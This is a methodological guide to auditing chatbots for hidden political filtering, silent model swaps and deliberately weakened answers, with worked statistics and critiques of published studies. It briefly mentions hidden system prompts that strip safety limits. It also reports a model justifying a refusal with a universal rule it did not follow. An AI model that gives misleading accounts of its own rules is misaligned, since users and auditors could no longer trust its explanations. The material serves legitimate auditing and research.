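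*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noise significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those with a probability close to 0 or 1. This noise could plausibly change the response to a borderline request from an answer to a refusal. It is a very poor explanation for a chatbot that refuses 20 out of 20 questions about one senator and answers 20 out of 20 about another.

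### What to record

Because the device, version, model, account and region can differ between runs, a tester should record them at the time of each run. It may be impossible to find out later which version or model was involved.

| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Device and app | Device model, operating system version, and the app's full build number or the browser version |
| Model | The label on the screen, the reasoning level, and any notice of a switch |
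| Time | When each run started, with the time zone |
| Place and language | Country, network, any VPN, the device's region setting, and the languages of the app and the prompt |
| Account | Creation date, plan, age category, and remaining usage allowance |
| Settings | Memory, custom instructions, web search, connected apps and parental controls |
| Conversation | Every message from the start of the chat, including failed attempts and error notices |
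| Screen | A recording that starts before the prompt and continues until the answer is complete |

The screen recording is worth making because a saved transcript may omit text that an output filter deleted.

Medical researchers who test chatbots already keep records like these. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* followed the CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) reporting guideline and recorded model identifiers, access routes, testing dates and prompting strategies. For *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, researchers in Shenyang asked every question from one computer on one internet connection, opened a new session for each, and turned off automatic browser updates during the five-day test.

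Some methods used in medical studies of chatbots don't suit tests for filtering. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* sensibly saved every answer word for word as soon as it appeared, but then removed interface elements outside the answer before analysing the text. In a test for filtering, those elements may be the best evidence, because they would include any small label showing that another model has taken over. The study also asked each question only once, to imitate a member of the public, but investigators can learn little from a single try when a filter might be intermittent.

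### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a user in Spain, writing in Spanish on an Android phone with a free account, reports that a chatbot refuses questions about a minister. A tester in Britain asks in English on an iPhone with a paid account and gets a full answer. The difference in country, language, phone or plan could explain the result.

Ideally, the tester first has the user repeat the question several times on the original phone and account, alternating with a control prompt about a different minister. If the refusals continue, the user changes one thing, such as the phone, and repeats the whole set. If the refusals then stop, the user switches back to see whether they return. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the change stopped the refusals or the company removed the filter in the meantime.

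Starting from the tester's own working setup is more convenient, but it can miss a filter that needs two conditions at once. If the chatbot filters only free accounts in Spain, a British tester with a paid account will see no filtering after switching to a free account at home, or after travelling to Spain with the paid one. The user's setup already meets both conditions, so changing either one makes the refusals stop.

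Some factors are hard to separate. For example, upgrading from a free plan to a paid one may change both the model and the usage limits. In that case, the tester can report that the refusal depends on the plan, but can't say which part of the plan matters.

### How many accounts a test needs

Staged rollouts make small tests much weaker than they look. Suppose a filter reaches 5% of accounts and always fires on those accounts. If 20 randomly chosen people test the product, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them has the filter and all of them honestly report that everything works normally.

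If a filter reaches a share *p* of accounts, the chance that *n* accounts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of encountering the filter at least once, a tester needs enough accounts to reduce that chance to 5%. For *p* = 0.05, *n* = log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4, so the test needs 59 accounts.

The same calculation works for a filter that affects every account but fires at random on one message in ten. A tester who sends 20 messages has a 12% chance of never triggering it (0.9²⁰), and one who sends 29 has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. A single account is enough, because each message has its own chance of triggering the filter.

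Testers can go wrong by treating a filter that applies only to certain accounts as if it acted at random on each message. If a filter reaches only 5% of accounts, a tester who sends 1,000 messages from one account still has at most a 5% chance of finding it, because sending more messages doesn't change whether that account is affected. The account is the independent unit, so the 1,000 messages amount to one observation of whether the filter reaches an account.

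A filter can also be limited in both ways, reaching 5% of accounts and firing on one message in ten within them. The tester can then trade messages against accounts, but only up to a point. These combinations each give a 95% chance of seeing the filter at least once:

| Messages per account | Accounts needed | Total messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 598 |
| 10 | 91 | 910 |
| 29 | 62 | 1,798 |

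Testers need at least 59 accounts, however many messages they send from each. Since adding an account usually takes more effort than sending a message, about ten messages on each of 91 accounts is probably a sensible compromise.

All these figures are valid only if the accounts are a random sample of the product's users, which they rarely are. Twenty colleagues in one newsroom may share a city, a network and a company subscription. If the company has so far applied the filter only to Android users in Brazil, tests on sixty iPhones in Berlin cannot detect it.

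A single refusal isn't conclusive either. If a chatbot refuses one message in a hundred by chance, a test that sends one message from each of 59 accounts will produce at least one refusal 45% of the time, even with no filter. The tester should repeat the prompt on the account that got the refusal, along with a control. A real filter should keep producing refusals, whereas a chance refusal probably won't recur.

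### When nobody can reproduce it

A failed replication is stronger evidence the more closely it matches the original conditions. If the user repeats the prompt 20 times within the hour, on the same account and version, and gets 20 normal answers, the chatbot almost certainly had no fixed rule against the prompt at that point. A filter may still block the prompt occasionally, or the company may have switched one off just before the retest. A single attempt by a stranger on another continent three months later provides almost no evidence about whether the original report was accurate.

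If 20 randomly chosen accounts all behave normally, a tester can say with 95% confidence that a filter that fires every time on the accounts it affects reaches no more than about 14% of accounts. This rules out a general filter, but not one being tried on 5% of accounts. Publishing the 14% limit therefore gives readers much more information than declaring the claim false.

NewsGuard, a company that audits how often chatbots repeat false news stories, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks later will probably get different outputs, because of updates, new reporting, and differences in subscription, location, language and earlier conversation. It argues that such a mismatch is not evidence that the original audit was flawed.

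This is correct, but a careless auditor could say the same. Readers can tell a careful auditor from a careless one only if the auditor kept the original prompts, settings and full responses. NewsGuard offers researchers newer false stories and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to check whether chatbots still have the general weakness, but not to confirm what a particular chatbot wrote on the day of the audit.

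## Differential testing with matched prompts and interfaces

Once a refusal recurs on a known account, device and app version, a differential test can show whether it depends on the alleged trigger. Anyone with a spreadsheet can run one, but a badly chosen comparison can invalidate the results.

### Building the pairs

Suppose users say that a chatbot is protecting Senator A from questions about a corruption scandal. The tester writes a list of questions about the scandal, then copies each one, changing only Senator A's name to Senator B's. Each pair should use a different question, because 60 copies of one question test only one wording. Pan and Xu (2026) kept their wording fixed in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, and they warn that calling the artist Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" might have changed the censorship they observed.

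To test whether a chatbot filters questions about Senator A, who was involved in a scandal, testers need to compare its answers with those about a Senator B who was involved in a scandal of about the same size. Otherwise, the chatbot may refuse more questions about Senator A only because it avoids scandals.

Prompts meant to differ in only one way can easily differ in another that could also affect the result. SpeechMap, an open project, asks chatbots to write contentious arguments and records which requests they refuse. According to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*, models complied with 61% of SpeechMap's requests to argue for traditional gender roles and 92.6% of requests to argue for the same roles reversed. Only the first request takes a side in a real political dispute, so the gap could come from bias against traditional views or from caution about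 live controversies, and we can't tell which from this pair alone.

To check that two prompts are equally sensitive, the tester can ask a few people who haven't heard the complaint to rate them. The tester can also send the pairs to another company's chatbot that nobody has accused of protecting Senator A. If that chatbot also refuses the Senator A questions more often, the prompts are probably not well matched.

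A filter may also react to a word rather than a subject. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) ran five million queries through five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on group identity terms, such as "black", to predict hate speech. It can therefore help to add a third version of each question that describes Senator A without the name. If the chatbot answers that version but refuses the one with the name, the name is probably the trigger.

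Two other sets of prompts make the results easier to interpret. Harmless questions, such as requests for recipes, show whether the service is working normally. A few questions that the chatbot openly refuses show whether the scoring method can recognise a refusal.

### Running the test

Each message should go into a new chat with memory turned off. The tester shuffles the pairs, tosses a coin to decide which message in each pair goes first, and sends both within a few minutes of each other. An update or outage is then unlikely to affect one senator's questions more than the other's.

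Each prompt also needs to be run several times, and three may not be enough. When Larsen ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, three responses were enough to identify the model's usual behaviour only about 95% of the time. Five runs is a reasonable compromise for a test with many pairs, and an odd number prevents ties.

Before sending anything, the tester should write down the prompts, the number of repeats, the definition of a refusal and the statistical test, and post this plan somewhere that records the date. Without a plan, the tester may be tempted to drop a prompt pair that doesn't fit the expected result, or to keep adding questions until the result looks convincing.

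The plan should also specify how testers will handle error messages. An error may come from an overloaded server or from a filter, so testers should count errors separately for each side of the comparison. If they discard all errors as technical failures, they could remove evidence of filtering from the results.

Testing many subjects raises the risk of a false positive. A person who runs separate tests on ten politicians has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level, even if the chatbot treats them all alike. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction for this. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 (0.05 / 10), the next smallest below 0.0056 (0.05 / 9), and so on until one misses its threshold. The correction has to include every comparison the tester ran, even those that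 showed no notable difference.

### Scoring the answers

The most reliable scoring question is whether the chatbot did what the user asked, though this can be hard to judge. SpeechMap has found responses in which a model directly refuses a request and then fully complies. The tester should decide in advance how to classify these.

Scoring should be blind, meaning the scorer doesn't know which side of the comparison a response came from. Someone else can replace both senators' names with "Senator X", hide the interface and shuffle the responses before two people score them separately.

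Raw agreement between scorers can mislead. Suppose two people each label 90% of the responses as answers and 10% as refusals. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 85% of the responses, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so their 85% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

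Large tests often use another LLM as the judge. When Larsen had two LLMs label the same responses, they agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. That level of agreement is good enough to detect a large gap between two subjects, but a small gap could come from the choice of judge.

Changing the judge model can change a test's results even when the responses stay the same. To save money, SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as its judge and rejudged 569,000 responses. About 5% of the labels changed. Only 849 responses moved directly between "complete" and "denial", and nearly all the other changes were into or out of "evasive". The overall share of complete answers fell only from 63.8% to 63.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 27.1% to 20.8%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. A tester who switched judges between rounds could mistake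 such shifts for changes in company policy.

Grading mistakes that affect both sides of a comparison equally usually make a real gap look smaller. Mistakes that affect one side more are more dangerous because they can create a false gap. For example, if a test compares two senators and only one is facing trial, a grader that counts any mention of legal risk as a refusal may wrongly record more refusals for that senator. Checking a sample of graded responses from each side by hand can catch this.

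### McNemar's test

Suppose the tester has 60 pairs and sends each prompt five times, which makes 600 messages. The five repeats first have to become a single value. A simple rule is to count a prompt as refused if the chatbot refused it at least three times out of five. Each pair then falls into one of four groups:

| | Answered about Senator B | Refused about Senator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered about Senator A** | 32 pairs | 4 pairs |
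| **Refused about Senator A** | 14 pairs | 10 pairs |

In 42 of the pairs, the chatbot treated both senators the same way, so those pairs can't show which senator it favours. In the other 18, which statisticians call discordant pairs, it refused only the question about Senator A 14 times and only the question about Senator B 4 times.

If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 18 tosses would give a split at least this uneven. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, and the number with four heads or fewer is:

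1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060 = 4,048

Dividing 4,048 by 262,144 gives 0.0154. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives p = 0.03. A chatbot that ignored the name would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. This is not the probability that the chatbot ignored the name, which also depends on how plausible the complaint was to begin with.

The result is fragile. If one pair had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 5 and p would have been 0.10. The test needs at least six discordant pairs to get p below 0.05, because with five, p is 0.06 even if all five point the same way.

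The exact test is also somewhat conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. It gives a p-value of 0.02 for the example. Either version is fine if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

The p-value doesn't measure how big the difference is. The chatbot refused 24 of the 60 questions about Senator A (40%) and 14 of the 60 about Senator B (23%), a gap of 17 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences within each pair, which here gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 30 points. The chatbot probably treats the two names differently, but the effect could be small or large.

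Skipping the step that turns five repeats into one value would be a serious mistake. If the chatbot always responded the same way to the same prompt, counting every message would turn 14 against 4 into 70 against 20, and p would fall below one in a million, even though the tester had asked no new questions. *evalci* warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

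The majority rule discards some information, because a prompt that the chatbot refused twice in five tries counts as answered, just like one it never refused. If the complaint is about an occasional filter, it is better to count each pair for whichever prompt got more refusals, leave out the ties and do the same coin-toss calculation. A more advanced option is a mixed-effects model, which uses every response and accounts for the similarity between responses to the same question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how these models relate to simpler paired comparisons.

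The number of pairs matters more than the number of repeats. If the chatbot refuses only the suspect prompt in 20% of pairs and only the control in 5%, a tester needs roughly 90 pairs for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. With 20 pairs, the test would usually miss a difference of that size.

### The website against the API

The same method can compare two interfaces, as Lipphardt and colleagues did for Gemini and ChatGPT. Their 100 statements were split equally among five categories: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs. Some were ordinary questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, while others were openly hateful.

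The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 from California during one week in October 2025. A script sent the statements to the APIs, but the websites blocked automation, so a researcher entered them there by hand. Each statement went into a new conversation on the website, and the researchers randomised the order. They collected one response per statement from each interface of each model, 400 in all.

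Two of the researchers, working together, compared the website and API responses to each statement and decided which was more moderated, meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparisons separately.

The paper's abstract reports that, according to GPT-4o, website responses were moderated 18% of the time for both products, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. The full results show that these figures are counts of discordant pairs, not refusal rates. GPT-4o rated Gemini's website response as more moderated than the API response for 18 of the 100 statements, less moderated for 9, and equally moderated for most of the rest.

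Lipphardt and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the judges with one another but not to compare the interfaces. Applying it to their published counts gives these results:

| Judge | Product | Website more moderated | API more moderated | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Gemini | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Two researchers | ChatGPT | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
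| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini | 42 | 6 | Below 0.000001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ChatGPT | 78 | 5 | Below 0.000001 |

All six rows show a difference in the same direction, which the paper treats as support for its conclusion, but the rows are not independent because they come from three judges rating the same two sets of responses. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, and the claim that the websites are stricter depends heavily on whether those ratings were accurate.

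The other judges give little reason for confidence. Claude and the researchers agreed only weakly on which response was more moderated, with a kappa of 0.24 for Gemini and 0.04 for ChatGPT. GPT-4o did no better overall, at 0.18 and 0.15. Claude may have detected subtle hedging that the others missed, but it may also have counted ordinary differences in style as moderation.

The LLM judges had instructions to count warnings and "significantly less detail" as signs of moderation, which made the second possibility more likely. Gemini's API responses were 34% longer than its website responses on average, so a judge could follow the instructions and mark the website as more moderated even if there was no filter. This can't explain the ChatGPT result, because ChatGPT's responses were longer on the website.

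The judges may not have been blind either. Their prompt had a space for a label beside each response, and the researchers don't say whether the labels named the interface. If they did, they might have biased an LLM judge toward rating responses from a public website as more cautious.

The researchers also used a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise censored text, to score each response separately. It labelled 82% of website responses and 58% of API responses as moderated. This gap seems to support the main finding, but it came entirely from ChatGPT, for which the classifier flagged 86% of website responses and 26% of API responses. For Gemini, it flagged fewer responses on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

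The experiment collected only one response per statement from each interface, so some of the differences must be random. Every test also used the line "You are an expert at responding to statements", but the API received it as a system prompt, while on the website the researcher had to put it in the user's message, beneath whatever system prompt the company supplied. Even a perfect judge could not have separated the effect of a filter from the effect of these different instructions.

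An API does not necessarily give access to a bare model either. SpeechMap reports that after xAI changed a system prompt it was adding to Grok 4 Fast, the reasoning version's score for completing requests rose from 77.5% to 94.1%. A tester who treated the API as an unfiltered baseline would have been comparing one set of hidden instructions with another.

A better test would send both suspect and control prompts through both interfaces. Suppose the website refuses 30% of the suspect prompts and 10% of the controls, while the API refuses 12% and 8%. The gap between the two sets of prompts is 20 percentage points on the website and 4 through the API, so the website adds about 16 points of refusals that are specific to the subject. This result wouldn't show which part of the website was responsible, but it would support a much stronger claim than the 2025 data can.

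### Requests to criticise different leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares countries instead of interfaces. The Board is an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, and it reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It put each target into seven fixed prompts, including "Make me a flyer critiquing" the target and a request for a satirical limerick. It repeated each prompt five times and sent 14,000 requests in total, of which 13,524 got a response.

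The requests went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services from an internet address in Australia. The Board turned off these services' content filters. Such filters can have a large effect. AIM Research reports that a moderation layer on Microsoft's Azure blocked nearly 60% of SpeechMap's prompts and that users could not fully disable it. The Board received no errors coded as content blocks, so its results probably reflect the models rather than the cloud filters.

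Its scoring was far more reliable than the website study's. For flyers and limericks, a response counted as a refusal if the model declined or wrote something neutral or flattering. Seven reviewers checked a sample of 390 responses, with two people scoring each one independently and without seeing the automatic label. Their agreement was 0.964 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and the automatic labels matched the final human decisions 97% of the time. Reviewers agree much more easily on whether a flyer criticises the king than on which of two essays is more cautious.

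The AI models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board's mixed-effects model gave an odds ratio of 8.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.10. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, it doesn't mean that refusals were 8.63 times as likely. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 3.2. The mixed-effects estimate is higher because it measures the difference for a given AI model and target, while the raw figure combines AI models that refused often with others that never did.

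The interval is wide despite the thousands of responses, probably because they covered only ten places. Adding an eleventh country would be much more useful for learning whether speech laws matter in general than repeating the prompts about Thailand more times.

The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same targets, and the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. It is therefore unlikely that the models simply avoid discussing the restrictive places. Requests involving violence were less useful for comparison because the models refused more than 90% of them for both groups, which left little room for a difference.

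Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, and fulfilled all five for one against Donald Trump. If the name made no difference, a split that extreme would happen less than 1% of the time. The model's refusal of a flyer about Turkey's president included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it did not apply that rule consistently, since it wrote the flyers against Trump. A model's explanation of a refusal is therefore poor evidence of a rule, even when it seems to quote one.

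The refusals also don't closely follow the laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers about Taiwan's president, though the Board classes Taiwan as permissive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced all five flyers about Turkey's president, though Turkey is on the restrictive list. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups, 23% and 24%.

The Board says it can't determine the cause, and its prompts don't rule out that some models refused because the user might be imprisoned, rather than to protect governments. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so changing the leader also changed how dangerous the protest would be. Carrying a flyer against the king is much riskier in Bangkok than in London. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation, but they generally did so for the permissive places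 too.

The opinion answers also suggest concern about safety. Among the responses that advised against protesting, 57% of those about restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% of those about permissive places.

The Board worries that someone organising a protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government might get less help, but it never asked for a flyer for a protest there. Better-matched prompts would keep the protest in Brisbane and change only the leader it targets, which would remove most of the difference in danger. If the gap remained, concern for the protesters would be a much less convincing explanation.

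Even then, the pattern could come from the models' training data without anyone having written a rule. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 extra examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model described China as an autocracy, and the retrained one described it as democratic. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found American chatbots vulnerable to the same kind of influence but found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence them.

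### Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu had a stronger reason to suspect deliberate filtering, because Chinese regulations explicitly require companies to restrict political content. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many were about events the Chinese government had censored on social media or people whose Wikipedia pages it had blocked.

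The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model, shuffling the question order each time. Because the questions shared a conversation, an early refusal could have made later refusals more likely. Shuffling prevents this from consistently affecting the same questions, but it doesn't remove the effect from a model's overall refusal rate.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

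Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short responses for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". This method agreed with human and LLM judgments more than 90% of the time, but it counts an honest "I do not know" as a refusal. It also misses false answers, such as one Chinese model's statement that the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, so the researchers measured accuracy separately. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between BaiChuan and the American models.

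Another possible explanation is that the Chinese models had only absorbed censorship from Chinese text. If so, they should have refused far less often in English. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This evidence against the explanation is useful but not decisive, because a model can learn from Chinese text to avoid a subject and then avoid it in English too.

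The 30 least sensitive questions served as controls. They covered subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss, at least from an approved viewpoint, and the researchers confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models were simply less capable or refused everything, the gaps would have been similar on both sets, so the sensitivity of the subjects mattered.

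This is good evidence that the four Chinese models treated sensitive Chinese politics differently, but weaker evidence about Chinese models in general. The 100 conversations make the estimate of each model's refusal rate more precise, but the comparison involves only nine models, most from 2023, and the five American ones came from two companies, Meta and OpenAI.

The evidence that regulation caused the refusals is weaker still. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That timing is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's origin in academic research could explain the difference just as well. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and does not establish a causal link. They think companies deliberately restrict answers to comply with the law, which is probably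 right, but their data would look much the same if the companies had trained their models on heavily censored text. Comparing a hosted chatbot with a downloaded copy of the same model can help narrow down the cause.

Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suggest the reason may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tester could turn this into a small differential test by asking for the same advice about Badaling, another popular section, and repeating both questions in new chats. If DeepSeek refused only the Mutianyu question, the tester could then ask about two other tourist sites, one with a Mao inscription and one without.

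## Detecting model swaps and quiet weakening of answers

A tester who suspects a block can count refusals. It is harder to detect a service that answers every question but uses a cheaper model or deliberately gives worse answers. The tester has to work out from ordinary-looking text whether the advertised model wrote it and whether its answers were deliberately weakened.

Researchers have made more progress on detecting model swaps, mostly by studying companies that resell access to others' models. A reseller can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

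### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the possible answers and the probability of each.

The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The one that worked best simply counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. A program averages this count over pairs of reference answers, pairs of suspect answers, and mixed pairs with one of each, then calculates:

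distance = (reference average) + (suspect average) − 2 × (mixed average)

If one model wrote everything, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose reference pairs match at 12 positions on average, suspect pairs at 16 and mixed pairs at 11. The distance is 12 + 16 − (2 × 11) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles the labels "reference" and "suspect" many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the two sources probably differ.

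In simulations, the test used 25 prompts that each asked for a Wikipedia paragraph to be continued, with about ten answers per prompt. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The differences included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

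A flag shows that the outputs differ, but not that anyone swapped the model. In a later audit, the test flagged a Mistral model on a service run by Hugging Face every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

### The rank-based uniformity test

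Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reported that missing space. Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service, but it works only for models whose weights the tester can download. It has five steps:

1. The tester takes 100 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and sends each one to the suspect service once.
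2. The tester runs the genuine model locally and generates 100 answers to each prompt.
3. A program scores every answer by how predictable it is to the genuine model. At each point in the text, that model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.
4. For each prompt, the program finds where the suspect answer's score falls among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83. The program breaks ties at random.
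5. The program tests whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The last step works because an answer from the genuine model comes from the same distribution as the local answers, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. If the model is genuine, about ten of the 100 percentiles should fall in each tenth of the range. Percentiles for a different model's answers tend to bunch together, often near one end.

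To measure the bunching, the program sorts the *n* percentiles from smallest (*r*₁) to largest (*r*ₙ) and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*-th percentile would fall if the spacing were even. The further the observed percentiles are from those positions, the larger ω² becomes.

The test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits, and it usually detected complete replacements better than model equality testing did. It was poor at detecting mild quantization. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, its average power across substitution rates was about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that a tester's chance of detecting a less precise copy depends on the model and the prompts.

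### Fingerprints from the edge of a model's knowledge

A tester can't download GPT or Claude, but can often reach them through an official API. *KBF* (knowledge boundary as fingerprint), by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), uses that API as the reference.

Nearly every model gives the same boiling point for water. For a very obscure chemical, even a single model may give a different number each time. For some questions in between, one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often answer differently. GPT-5.4, for example, consistently gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

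First, the tester has the official model propose such facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, biology and programming, and then asks about each one again with different wording and settings. The tester keeps only the questions with stable answers, and can also drop any that a cheap model answers the same way. The rules for a match vary by field, so boiling points may differ by 3 °C but chromosome counts must be identical.

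Next, the tester asks the official model every question again to see how often it contradicts itself. GPT-5.4 did so on about five of its 317 questions, or 1.6%. Because that rate could be low by chance, the method uses the upper 99% confidence limit, about 4.1%.

Finally, the tester puts the same questions to the suspect service, counts the mismatches, and calculates how likely that many would be if the true rate were 4.1%. For GPT-5.4, about 20 mismatches out of 317 would bring p below 0.05.

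Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. The method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same or a lower price tier than the advertised model, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the replacement was in a higher price tier. Those misses hardly matter for catching a dishonest reseller, but they would matter to someone who wanted to detect every change of model.

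Sixteen checks are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms in 16, the true rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Another 28 clean checks in September 2026 lower that limit to about 7%.

The researchers then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were listed as Claude models. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatched answers to 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% when the real model was checked against itself. Two of the other flagged endpoints had mismatch rates of only 8% to 9%, close to the threshold. The researchers say finding the cause of any mismatch would take further evidence.

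### Honest differences between services

Two honest companies can serve the same model with different temperatures, system prompts or repetition penalties. Testers who ignore these differences will wrongly accuse honest companies, but allowing for the differences may cause them to miss dishonest ones.

Model equality testing has run into both problems. It raised false alarms in 29 of 30 checks when Fang and colleagues changed the system prompts and other settings of genuine models. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapted this test and the rank-based test to tolerate honest differences, but neither could then detect a service that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests. Both papers promote rival methods, so their comparisons may have been unfavorable to the older ones, but their results are consistent with each other.

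*API-TAIL* proposes adjusting for any shift that affects all the answers, then counting the individual answers that still look unusual for the advertised model. The method requires the model's weights. In the paper's four main experiments, it detected substitution between 33% and 100% of the time when 10% of the answers came from another model. With one substitute under default settings, it detected nothing.

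### Why a consumer app rarely allows these tests

| Method | What the tester needs as a reference | Messages to the suspect service |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from the genuine model under the same settings | About 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The genuine model's weights and a computer that can run them | 100 |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprint | An official API for the advertised model | 105 to 681 short questions, about ten per message |

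A consumer app usually fails the first requirement, because nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of the whole product. The API may offer a model with the same name, but the app adds its own system prompt, memory and search. A search tool could also look up the boiling points and invalidate the fingerprint. Apps rarely let users set the temperature, and many block automated messages, so a tester would have to type hundreds of prompts by hand. Some apps also switch models openly and by design, as ChatGPT does with its router and its separate safety router.

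If the company itself is under suspicion, its official API isn't a reliable reference, because a company that weakened a model in both the app and the API would pass a test that compared the two.

These tests are also designed to find services that swap models to save money, not because of the topic. If an app sends only questions about Senator A to a weaker model, questions about boiling points will still reach the usual model and the app will pass. A tester could try adding the same few fingerprint questions to a message that asks about Senator A and to one that asks about Senator B. If the fingerprint changes only when Senator A appears, the app is probably rerouting those messages.

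### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Even a perfect test for model swaps could miss a company that keeps the advertised model but makes it worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026.

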